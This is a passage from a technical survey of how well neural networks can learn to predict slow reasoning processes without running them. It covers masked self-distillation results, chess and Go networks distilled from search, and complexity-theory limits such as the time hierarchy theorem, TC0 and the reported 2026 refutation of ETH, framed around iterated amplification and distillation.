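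A shortage of good data probably explains part of Yu and colleagues' failure, which looked like a limit on distillation. Mistral is a tenth of the size of their model and was also trained on bare answers, but it had about 378,000 examples and reached 38%.

### Hiding part of the reasoning

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a problem and the first part of a piece of reasoning that led to the right answer, while the student receives only the problem and writes a response. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token of that response closer to the teacher's, so the student learns to continue as if it had already done the reasoning that only the teacher received.

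The researchers tried this on GSM8K and on graph colouring, in which the model has to give each of ten points a colour so that no two linked points match. The training graphs had 18 links and needed three or four colours. A harder set had 30 links and needed six. These are Qwen3-4B's scores, with the average length of its responses in tokens:

| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs |
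|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning off | 86% (258) | 29% (1,576) | 14% (1,254) |
| Before training, reasoning on | 94% (2,332) | 92% (6,185) | 45% (15,489) |
| After training, 70% of reasoning hidden | 93% (1,124) | 98% (3,274) | 80% (6,906) |
| After training, all reasoning hidden | 91% (302) | 12% (67) | 11% (66) |

With all the reasoning hidden, the model kept most of its accuracy on GSM8K with an eighth of the text. But it already scored 86% with reasoning off, and 300 tokens is far more than it needs to state a number, so it could still work through the problem in its answer. The training also didn't carry over to harder maths. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the same model scored 18%, compared with 19% before training and 61% with reasoning on.

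Training a model to answer immediately can easily move its reasoning into the answer. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a model learned from a version of itself that had reasoning on. Its answers with reasoning off then grew from about 3,700 tokens to between 14,000 and 18,600, depending on the method. A model that has learned to reason in its answers is no use as a fast predictor.

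When Qwen3-4B stopped writing out its working on graph colouring, its accuracy on familiar graphs fell to 12%, lower than before training. Kalwar and colleagues also trained the model in the ordinary way on finished colourings. It then reached 89% on the same kind of graph but only 11% on the harder set, and it could no longer solve any GSM8K problems. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary training ran for 30,000 steps and the other for 200. The task also slightly overstates how well the model answers immediately, because the model names the ten colours one at a time and can take the earlier ones into account.

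Hiding only part of the reasoning worked best. With 70% hidden, the model did better on both sets of graphs than it did with full reasoning, and it wrote about half as much. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the hidden part of the computation moved into the model's weights. As evidence, they note that the remaining reasoning usually began abruptly, as if in the middle of a thought.

That is plausible, but some of the missing text may have been unnecessary. In a control on GSM8K, the teacher saw none of the reasoning in advance, so the student had nothing to absorb. After training, the student still scored 93.5% with responses that averaged 1,061 tokens, less than half the 2,332 that the original model averaged with reasoning on. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model now does the rest internally.

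The savings were also small on Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained with part of the reasoning hidden were as accurate as the original with reasoning on, but wrote only a few hundred fewer tokens on familiar puzzles. On puzzles with five numbers instead of three or four, they wrote more than the original.

### Why multiplication compresses and colouring doesn't

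Nine-digit multiplication takes more steps than colouring ten points, so the total amount of work can't explain the difference. The number of steps that must be done one after another matters more. The 81 one-digit products in a nine-digit multiplication don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them all at once and then add them up. In graph colouring, each choice limits the others, and a bad early choice may have to be undone.

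*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps, each depending on the one before, a model can learn to take before it writes anything. The puzzle is like a map on which several roads lead out of a town, each passing through the same number of villages. The model sees a list of which places are next to each other and has to say which village to visit first to reach the end of a particular road. All the roads look alike from the town, so the model has to trace the route village by village.

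The models were trained only on the correct first village, with no hints about the rest of the route. A small network trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead. The vastly larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached only five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't train, reached seven using examples in its prompt. The standard for reaching a given number of steps was lenient, since a model only had to do reliably better than guessing for at least one number of roads.

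Models that had trained on five-step routes could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. So the models could carry out eight steps, but they couldn't discover how from the answers alone. When they could write out the route, they learned to look 20 steps ahead almost at once. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small networks learned at least 15 steps because their training included short routes as well as long ones.

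This is encouraging for IDA, which starts with easy questions and makes them harder each round, much as Deng and colleagues remove a few tokens at a time. A model trained only on the final verdicts of long fact-checks has no such gradual progression. If reaching a verdict takes ten dependent steps, the model might learn nothing about the process and rely on surface features of the claim instead.

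Regular structure also helps, but ordinary training doesn't always find it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analysed a model whose written reasoning was gradually removed during training, and found that it had learned which distant digits affect each digit of the product. Training on answers alone doesn't steer a model towards learning those connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits are distant only because we write numbers in a line. If they are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring digits, and a network with 321 weights can multiply by repeating one local operation. That network still works step by step, so it isn't an immediate predictor, but it shows how simple the underlying pattern is.

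Some reasoning is also regular in a looser sense, because a model works out the same general lesson every time. In a simulated household task in *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. With reasoning off, it put the tomato in without cooling it, then just looked around twenty times. The researchers drew general rules from the model's reasoning on 50 practice tasks and added them to its prompt. With reasoning still off, the rules recovered at least 55% of the benefit of reasoning on each of the four benchmarks, and more than all of it on the household tasks. A fast predictor of fact-checks could presumably learn PolitiFact's burden of proof in the same way, but it would still have to do any reasoning specific to the claim.

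Finally, the training examples have to cover the problems the model will be given. The drop from 89% to 11% on graphs with more links shows this most clearly, because anyone who had tested the model only on familiar graphs would have thought it had learned to colour graphs. Good coverage is easy to get when a computer can produce the labels. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 examples for each size of multiplication. If each label needed five hours of careful human judgment, that many would take about 2,000 people a full year, so nearly all the labels would have to come from a model.

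## How much of a game search can a network learn to predict?

In chess, a network can learn enough from a search-based engine to beat very strong human players at fast games without doing any search itself. It is still clearly weaker than that engine, especially when a position depends on a long forced sequence of moves.

Games are also where repeated distillation has gone furthest, because a program can produce millions of labels by playing against itself.

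### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. In the general approach, also called expert iteration, a slow expert built from a network produces that network's training labels.

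The network looks at a position and gives two outputs in one forward pass. The policy is a probability for each move, and the value is an estimate of who will win. Training goes round the following loop:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of every move along the line.
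2. The program counts how many simulations tried each possible next move, turns the counts into probabilities and picks its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's policy closer to the search's probabilities for each position, and its value closer to the final result.
5. The next games use the updated network, which makes the search stronger too.

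In each simulation, the search has to balance moves that look good against moves it has hardly tried. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for a small chess system of this type. The search picks the move with the highest Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n), where Q is the move's average value so far (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), P is its probability under the policy, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move.

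Suppose the policy gives 60% to a move that wins a pawn and 30% to a quiet move. After 100 visits, the capture has had 70 and averages 0.10, while the quiet move has had 20 and averages 0.05. The capture scores 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23 and the quiet move scores 0.05 + 0.21 = 0.26, so the next simulation tries the quiet move. If the search finds a dangerous reply to the capture, the capture's average falls and the quiet move gets most of the remaining visits. The final counts might be 400 and 1,100 out of 1,600. The policy's label for this position would then be 25% and 69%, instead of the 60% and 30% the policy first gave.

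Silver and colleagues combine both goals in one quantity that training makes as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the difference between the value v and the actual result z. The second penalises low policy probabilities p for moves with high search probabilities π. The third penalises large weights.

The search amplifies the network and training distils the search, much as in IDA, but with a fixed algorithm in place of the human expert. If the network predicted the search perfectly, searching would no longer change its policy. The network would then be like Christiano's oracle, whose answers stay the same however much more thinking a person does with its help. No system described below comes close to predicting its search perfectly.

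### The network without its search

Elo rating is the usual measure of playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, the same network played its most probable move and had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap between the network alone and the full program means that the network would win about one in 200,000 games.

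*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured the same gap in chess for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Braun measured the gap at several search depths. The studies use different rating scales, so only ratings from the same study are directly comparable.

| System | Search per move | Policy alone | With search | Gap |
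|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's chess system | 100 simulations | 1,658 | 2,456 | 798 |
| Braun's chess system | 1,000 simulations | 1,658 | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| Braun's chess system | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

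The largest gaps exaggerate how much distillation loses, because those programs searched much longer in the test than they did when producing labels. AlphaGo Zero's training searches took about 0.4 seconds. Braun's used 300 to 600 simulations, so the network is probably 800 to 1,270 points weaker than the search it was learning to predict, which is still a large gap.

Looking one move ahead recovers part of the lost playing strength. When Leela's network evaluated the position after each legal move and played the move with the best evaluation, its rating rose from 2,292 to 2,418.

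### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues first released their study as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They trained their networks on labels from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Because those labels didn't depend on the networks, the study is a cleaner test of how well a network can predict a fixed, slow process.

The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one machine about 24 years. The networks learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges each estimate fell into. In a game, a network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

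| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million weights | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million weights | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million weights | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the largest network was rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, the chess engine whose evaluations it was trained to predict, and Stockfish did best at every level of puzzle difficulty.

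The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings aren't on the same scale, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In most of the network's losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

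Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the word "grandmaster" overstates the evidence. Online blitz ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The network also had help from Stockfish. Because the labels gave every forced win a 100% chance, the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. Its developers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gave all of them a more than 99% chance of winning.

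The networks also played worse in unfamiliar kinds of position. In Fischer random chess, which starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, the smallest network's rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

The type of label also matters. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of examples, and a network that learned only Stockfish's chosen move scored about 250 points lower than one that learned the estimated chance of winning. They suspect this is because the chosen move doesn't show how good the alternatives were. If the same is true of human judgments, a panel's probability for each possible verdict would be a more useful label than the verdict alone.

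### Later networks

The strongest networks since then have narrowed the gap with much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million weights on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. The network treats each square as a token and adapts to the ways pieces move. When it played its most probable move, it reached a rating of 2,374, higher than the 2,299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network, and used less than a fiftieth as much computation per move. When it scored every legal move instead, it reached 2,466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.

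These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested Ruoss and colleagues' three networks against Stockfish and rated them between 2,403 and 2,584, with the middle-sized network rated highest.

Puzzles with a forced checkmate show more precisely where prediction fails. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on mates of different lengths, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

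| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, and its first move also appears to be harder to find. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the puzzles are otherwise similar, dividing the mate-in-five score of 58.0 by the mate-in-four score of 77.2 suggests that the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two.

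When a network fails a chess puzzle, it often still ranks the right move highly. In 71% of the puzzles that the Chessformer network failed, the solution was its second choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead inside an earlier Leela network. Miłosz and colleagues describe similar research in which the middle layers often found the winning move, but the final layers replaced it with a safer one.

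They also argue that predicting a search is the wrong training goal for a network that will play without one, because the search's visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move. The training positions also come from games played with search, while a weaker player gets into different kinds of difficult positions. They continued training the network on its own games without search, which raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% but its rating by only about 17 points. A version that they trained only on puzzles solved more puzzles than any of the others but lost 258 rating points. Accuracy on difficult cases can therefore be a misleading measure of how good a predictor is overall.

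Another approach is to teach the network the intermediate steps. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a network to predict future positions as well as the next move. This network rated 653 points above one that predicted only the move, and 542 above one that used 100 simulations of tree search. Both of those networks were weak players, but the result fits the evidence from language models that intermediate steps make a long process easier to learn.

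### Trading search for training

A network that has trained for longer needs less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models, saved copies at different stages of training and tested some of the copies for 9 × 9 boards with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15. These reductions stop once the search is down to a single position.

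The result surprised Jones, who had assumed that search needed much less compute than training. On reflection, Jones attributed the difference to the fact that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. But training happens once, while search is repeated on every move. A large amount of training could therefore easily be worthwhile for a fact-checking model that makes millions of predictions, but running the slow process makes more sense for a question that comes up once.

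The exchange rate may not hold for harder problems. On a 9 × 9 board, a model can learn to play perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also grew predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but warned that its results might not apply to the much larger games of Go, chess and shogi.

### When nothing decides who won

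AlphaZero has two sources of labels, and IDA has an equivalent only for the first. The policy learns from a search that uses the network, just as an IDA model learns from a person who uses the model. The value learns from the result of the game. That result depends on how well both sides played, but the rules of the game determine who won, even if the network's evaluations are wrong.

Braun accidentally showed what can happen when that correction weakens. An earlier version of the chess system left the ends of very long games out of its main training data so that noisy positions wouldn't dominate. It also searched those late positions less deeply. The network got worse at finishing games it was winning, so more games reached the maximum length without a result. The system labelled the whole of each unfinished game with an estimate from a shallow search. Those unreliable labels made the network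 worse still, and even more games went unfinished. At the worst point, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of new training examples had labels from these shallow searches.

Braun fixed the problem by running a full search where a game was cut off and by putting searched endgames back into training. Several other settings changed at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each change helped.

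Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned well without any game results, but their labels came from Stockfish, whose estimates didn't depend on the networks, so the networks' mistakes couldn't affect later labels. An outside correction, such as game results, matters much more when distillation is repeated and the model helps produce its own labels.

It is also easier to notice in games when a model has got worse. Braun's system once replaced its network with a larger one that fitted the training data better. The larger network turned out to be about 270 points weaker, and Braun now requires a new network to play about as well as the current one in matches before replacing it. Two models that predict what a city should value can't be tested in such a match. Comparing their answers with more careful human judgments would only measure agreement with the slow process.

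Exact rules help the search too. Every line it examines could occur in a game, and the rules determine the result of any line that reaches the end. By contrast, a person who breaks a policy question into subquestions might leave out the most important one, and answering the others more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission.

Some judgments are more like games than others because they can be checked against an outcome. In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, the city could eventually check a forecast against passenger numbers, but it couldn't use them to determine whether it was right to put shorter journeys ahead of cheaper fares.

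## What can be proved about predicting a computation without running it?

No predictor can be right about every program while running much faster than the programs themselves. Mathematicians proved this in the 1960s, and better training can't change it. A fast predictor could still be right about nearly all the programs anyone cares about. More specific limits, such as what a neural network can do in one forward pass, mostly depend on unproved assumptions, and a famous assumption of this kind was shown to be false in October 2026.

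### A program that defeats its own predictor

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For almost any time limit T that grows with the length of the input, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in T steps but not in substantially fewer. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² steps on an input of n characters, but not in about n steps.

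The proof turns a supposed fast predictor against itself:

1. Take the question "Will program x answer yes within T steps if its input is its own text?" A computer can settle this by running x for T steps.
2. Suppose a predictor P always answers this question correctly in far fewer than T steps.
3. Write a program D that takes any text x, runs P on it and gives the opposite answer. D takes only slightly longer than P, so it finishes within T steps.
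4. Run D on its own text. If P predicts that D will answer yes, D answers no. If P predicts that it won't, D answers yes. P is wrong either way.

P can be a neural network, in which case D contains a copy of all P's weights. Training P on D doesn't help, because the retrained network has a new D. You can make any number of other programs that P fails on by adding unused lines to D.

Running x and counting its steps takes a little longer than T because one program has to simulate another, so the theorem rules out only predictors whose running time grows more slowly than T/log T. For a trillion steps, log T is about 40, which is small compared with the speedup a fast predictor would need to provide.

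A forward pass over n tokens takes roughly n² operations, so by the theorem there are problems that a computer can solve in n³ steps but that no single forward pass can solve. If programs have no time limit, a similar argument shows that no predictor, however slow, can always tell whether a program will stop. The Code World Model scored 94% on a test using small programs that might run forever. It could improve to 100% on that test, but not on all programs.

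### Right about the inputs that matter

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that any fast predictor fails on some programs, but the proof uses programs constructed specifically to make that predictor fail. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast predictor that correctly predicts a loop that sums numbers, every contest program ever written, or what PolitiFact will publish next year.

The same distinction matters for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each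 pair, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. A fact-checker's search for one document that settles a claim has the same form, since the document is easy to recognise once found.

Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast method works for every search of this kind. But he points out that neural networks could still work fine on the problems people actually have. Existing software already does well on many of the hardest problems in NP. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) gives the example of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, where tools can often solve practical cases or come close.

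Ordinary inputs can be hard too. People design cryptographic hashes so that even a typical input gives an output that is hard to guess. The inputs may also come from someone who wants the predictor to fail, such as a debater trying to win over a trained judge. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is then a poor guide to how well the predictor will do.

### The assumption that failed in 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. But even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show how long the hard problems take to solve, so researchers often started from a stronger assumption.

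The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to the strong version, SETH, the running time of the best possible method gets closer to that of trying every setting as the conditions get longer.

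Both are false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm that OpenAI's AI found, in which the exponent is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n) instead of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. These limits had rested on the two hypotheses:

| Limit | Assumption it rested on |
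|---|---|
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n | ETH |
| Finding a group of k mutual friends can't be much faster than trying every group of k | ETH |
| Finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n can't take much less than n² steps | SETH |

The first limit is now known to be false too. Finding the largest group can be translated into a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of people, so the new algorithm speeds it up as well. The other two limits are no longer supported but may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Two similar conjectures were also disproved that month. One was that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports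 a method that takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves roughly 1%, before counting any overhead. The other concerned shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent dropped from 3 to 2.9995.

The new 3-SAT method has no practical use either. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possible solution unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it doesn't improve on existing methods for the tour of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

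The refutation doesn't affect the time hierarchy theorem, which needs no assumption, but it is a reason for caution about other limits that experts believe without proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture.

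### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has limited depth as well as limited time in one forward pass. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much the limited depth restricts it. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of gates that take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

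TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT gates can take any number of inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can do anything a transformer can do in one forward pass. The proof assumes that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a few times log n bits. With 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and ten bits have only 1,024 possible values, so a circuit can store any function of them as a table. The rest of a layer mostly adds up information from all the tokens, which majority gates can do at a fixed depth. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the depth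 that addition needs. If a were 5, a 100-layer transformer would become a circuit 1,903 gates deep, regardless of the input's length.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) describes the same limit in another way. Any yes-or-no decision that such a transformer makes in one pass can be written as a fixed sentence of logic that uses only "every", "some" and "most" to refer to positions in the text.

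Many computations are in TC⁰, including sorting, multiplication and adding a long list of numbers. This fits with how well a small GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

Following five objects through a long series of different shuffles is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Rahmani's test program, which shuffled the values of five variables, is an instance of it. The problem belongs to NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It is also as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, the two classes would be the same.

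Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, so the claim that a transformer can't follow arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass depends on assuming that they do. ETH's failure doesn't refute this assumption, and the algebraic proof from November doesn't establish it. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes of this sort. The lack of a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ also affects more practical questions. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) had to leave open whether TC⁰ circuits can work out what a student knows when each concept builds on others.

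One limit on IDA can be proved without any assumption. A transformer's forward pass can be computed with very little memory, enough for a fixed number of counters. Suppose a question splits in two, and its parts split again, for as many levels as the question has characters. A tree like that can solve problems that need more memory, by a theorem about memory much like the one about time. So no transformer can match the tree on every question in a single pass, as Evans and colleagues warned.

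### How far a shortcut can reach

Even if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the limit on shuffles may never matter in practice. To follow 128 shuffles, a network can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. That leaves 64 shuffles. Repeating the step leaves 32, and after seven rounds there is a single shuffle with the same effect as the whole series. If each round took one layer, 30 layers could handle about a billion shuffles.

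Some processes need even fewer layers. One example is a toy robot on a ring of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. It starts on square 0, facing square 1, and follows a list of instructions. "Go" moves it forward one square, and "turn" makes it face the other way.

| Instruction | Robot's square afterwards | Turns so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Go | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Turn | 2 | 1 | 0 |
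| Go | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Go | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Go | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| Go | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Turn | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Following the robot takes one step per instruction, and each step depends on the one before. The last two columns give the same answer without following the robot. Each "go" adds 1 if the number of turns up to that point is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd. These contributions add up to −2, and two squares back from 0 is square 6. A network can do all the counts at once and then the sum, so it needs the same few layers for eight instructions or eight thousand.

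Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts with a fixed number of layers exist for many processes with a limited number of states. They used Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks such a process into simple parts like counters and switches. The robot has two parts, a switch for its direction and a counter for its position, and the network handles one after the other. Five shuffled objects don't break down this way, so they need the slower method of combining in pairs.

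The robot example may also explain why the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues' networks learned failed on unfamiliar lengths. A network trained on lists of up to 100 instructions only encounters totals between −100 and 100. It could learn which square goes with each of those totals without learning a rule that works for 250. A model that follows the robot step by step doesn't have this problem, because the robot always moves one square from one of eight familiar positions.

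So when a model fails to predict a process with few states, it usually has enough layers but didn't learn the method in training, as in Xu and colleagues' road puzzle.

Depth matters much more when a process can be in a huge number of states. Combining shuffles in pairs works because five objects have only 120 possible orders, so it is easy to write down what a series of shuffles does to each order. A program with ten 32-bit variables has about 10⁹⁶ possible states. Unless the program has some special structure, a network that starts on the second half of the run before finishing the first would have to work out where the second half leads from every one of those states. Most computer scientists think some fairly fast computations can't be done in a small number of parallel rounds, but this is also unproved.

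Human deliberation has the same difficulty. An editor's work on the third day of a fact-check depends on the findings from the first two. A predictor can predict the verdict without following the fact-check only if most of the possible findings would lead to the same verdict, or if it can predict the findings themselves.

### What each written step adds

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing a chain of thought T tokens long. It writes down the value of one gate at a time, so each forward pass only has to look up the next gate's inputs and calculate its value. For the five objects, it writes down their order after each shuffle.

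Merrill and Sabharwal asked how the power of a transformer depends on the number of written steps, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). For an input of n tokens, the results are roughly these:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing that needs more memory than a fixed number of counters |
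| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states that reads the input once, such as the robot or the five objects, but nothing that needs much more memory than the input itself takes up |
| Any fixed power of n | Everything that an ordinary computer can do in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

For a 1,000-token problem, log n is about ten, and ten written steps add little, while a thousand steps are enough to follow a thousand shuffles. If a problem has a long chain of dependent steps, brief reasoning may therefore help much less than its length suggests.

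Li and colleagues proved that chain of thought adds computational power when the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, their result depends on the assumption that some problems with polynomial-size circuits lie outside TC⁰.

In this theory, filler tokens can't replace written reasoning. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), a transformer with enough of these meaningless tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰, because each extra token can compute one part of a circuit. But the circuit still has a fixed depth, so filler can't let the transformer solve problems outside TC⁰. This fits Claude Opus 4.5's results on competition problems, where filler helped far less than reasoning did.

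None of this reduces the computation needed for prediction, since Li and colleagues' transformer writes one token for every gate. The results are also about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal did not analyse whether training would find those weights, and the experiments on answers without reasoning suggest that it often doesn't.

### Prices for unfinished computations

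A predictor that can't be right every time could still give good probabilities. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, and a program's output follows from its code. By that standard, anyone who had read the code of the contest program above should have been certain at once that it prints 251,502. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a partial solution, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarises.

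One approach treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day, the market sets a price for each claim under consideration, and a separate process adds newly proved claims to a list. That process might just run programs and record their outputs.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at the market's prices. The time a computer needs to carry out the strategy on day n must grow no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The possible winnings and losses are those from every way the open claims could turn out that doesn't contradict what the process has proved so far. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

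This condition implies that every price in a logical inductor eventually settles down. If the price of a claim kept swinging past 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. That trader would exploit the market, which the condition rules out.

A similar argument shows that a logical inductor can predict computations before they finish. Take the claims that the summing loop prints n(n + 1)/2 for n = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with one new claim each day. By day 20, running the loop would take 10²⁰ additions. A trader who knows the formula can buy a share whenever the newest claim is priced below 90 cents, and wait for earlier bets to pay out before risking more. Every bet eventually pays $1, so if the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would make unlimited money. The price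 of each new claim must therefore eventually stay above 90 cents, and by the same argument above 99 cents, long before anyone could run the loop.

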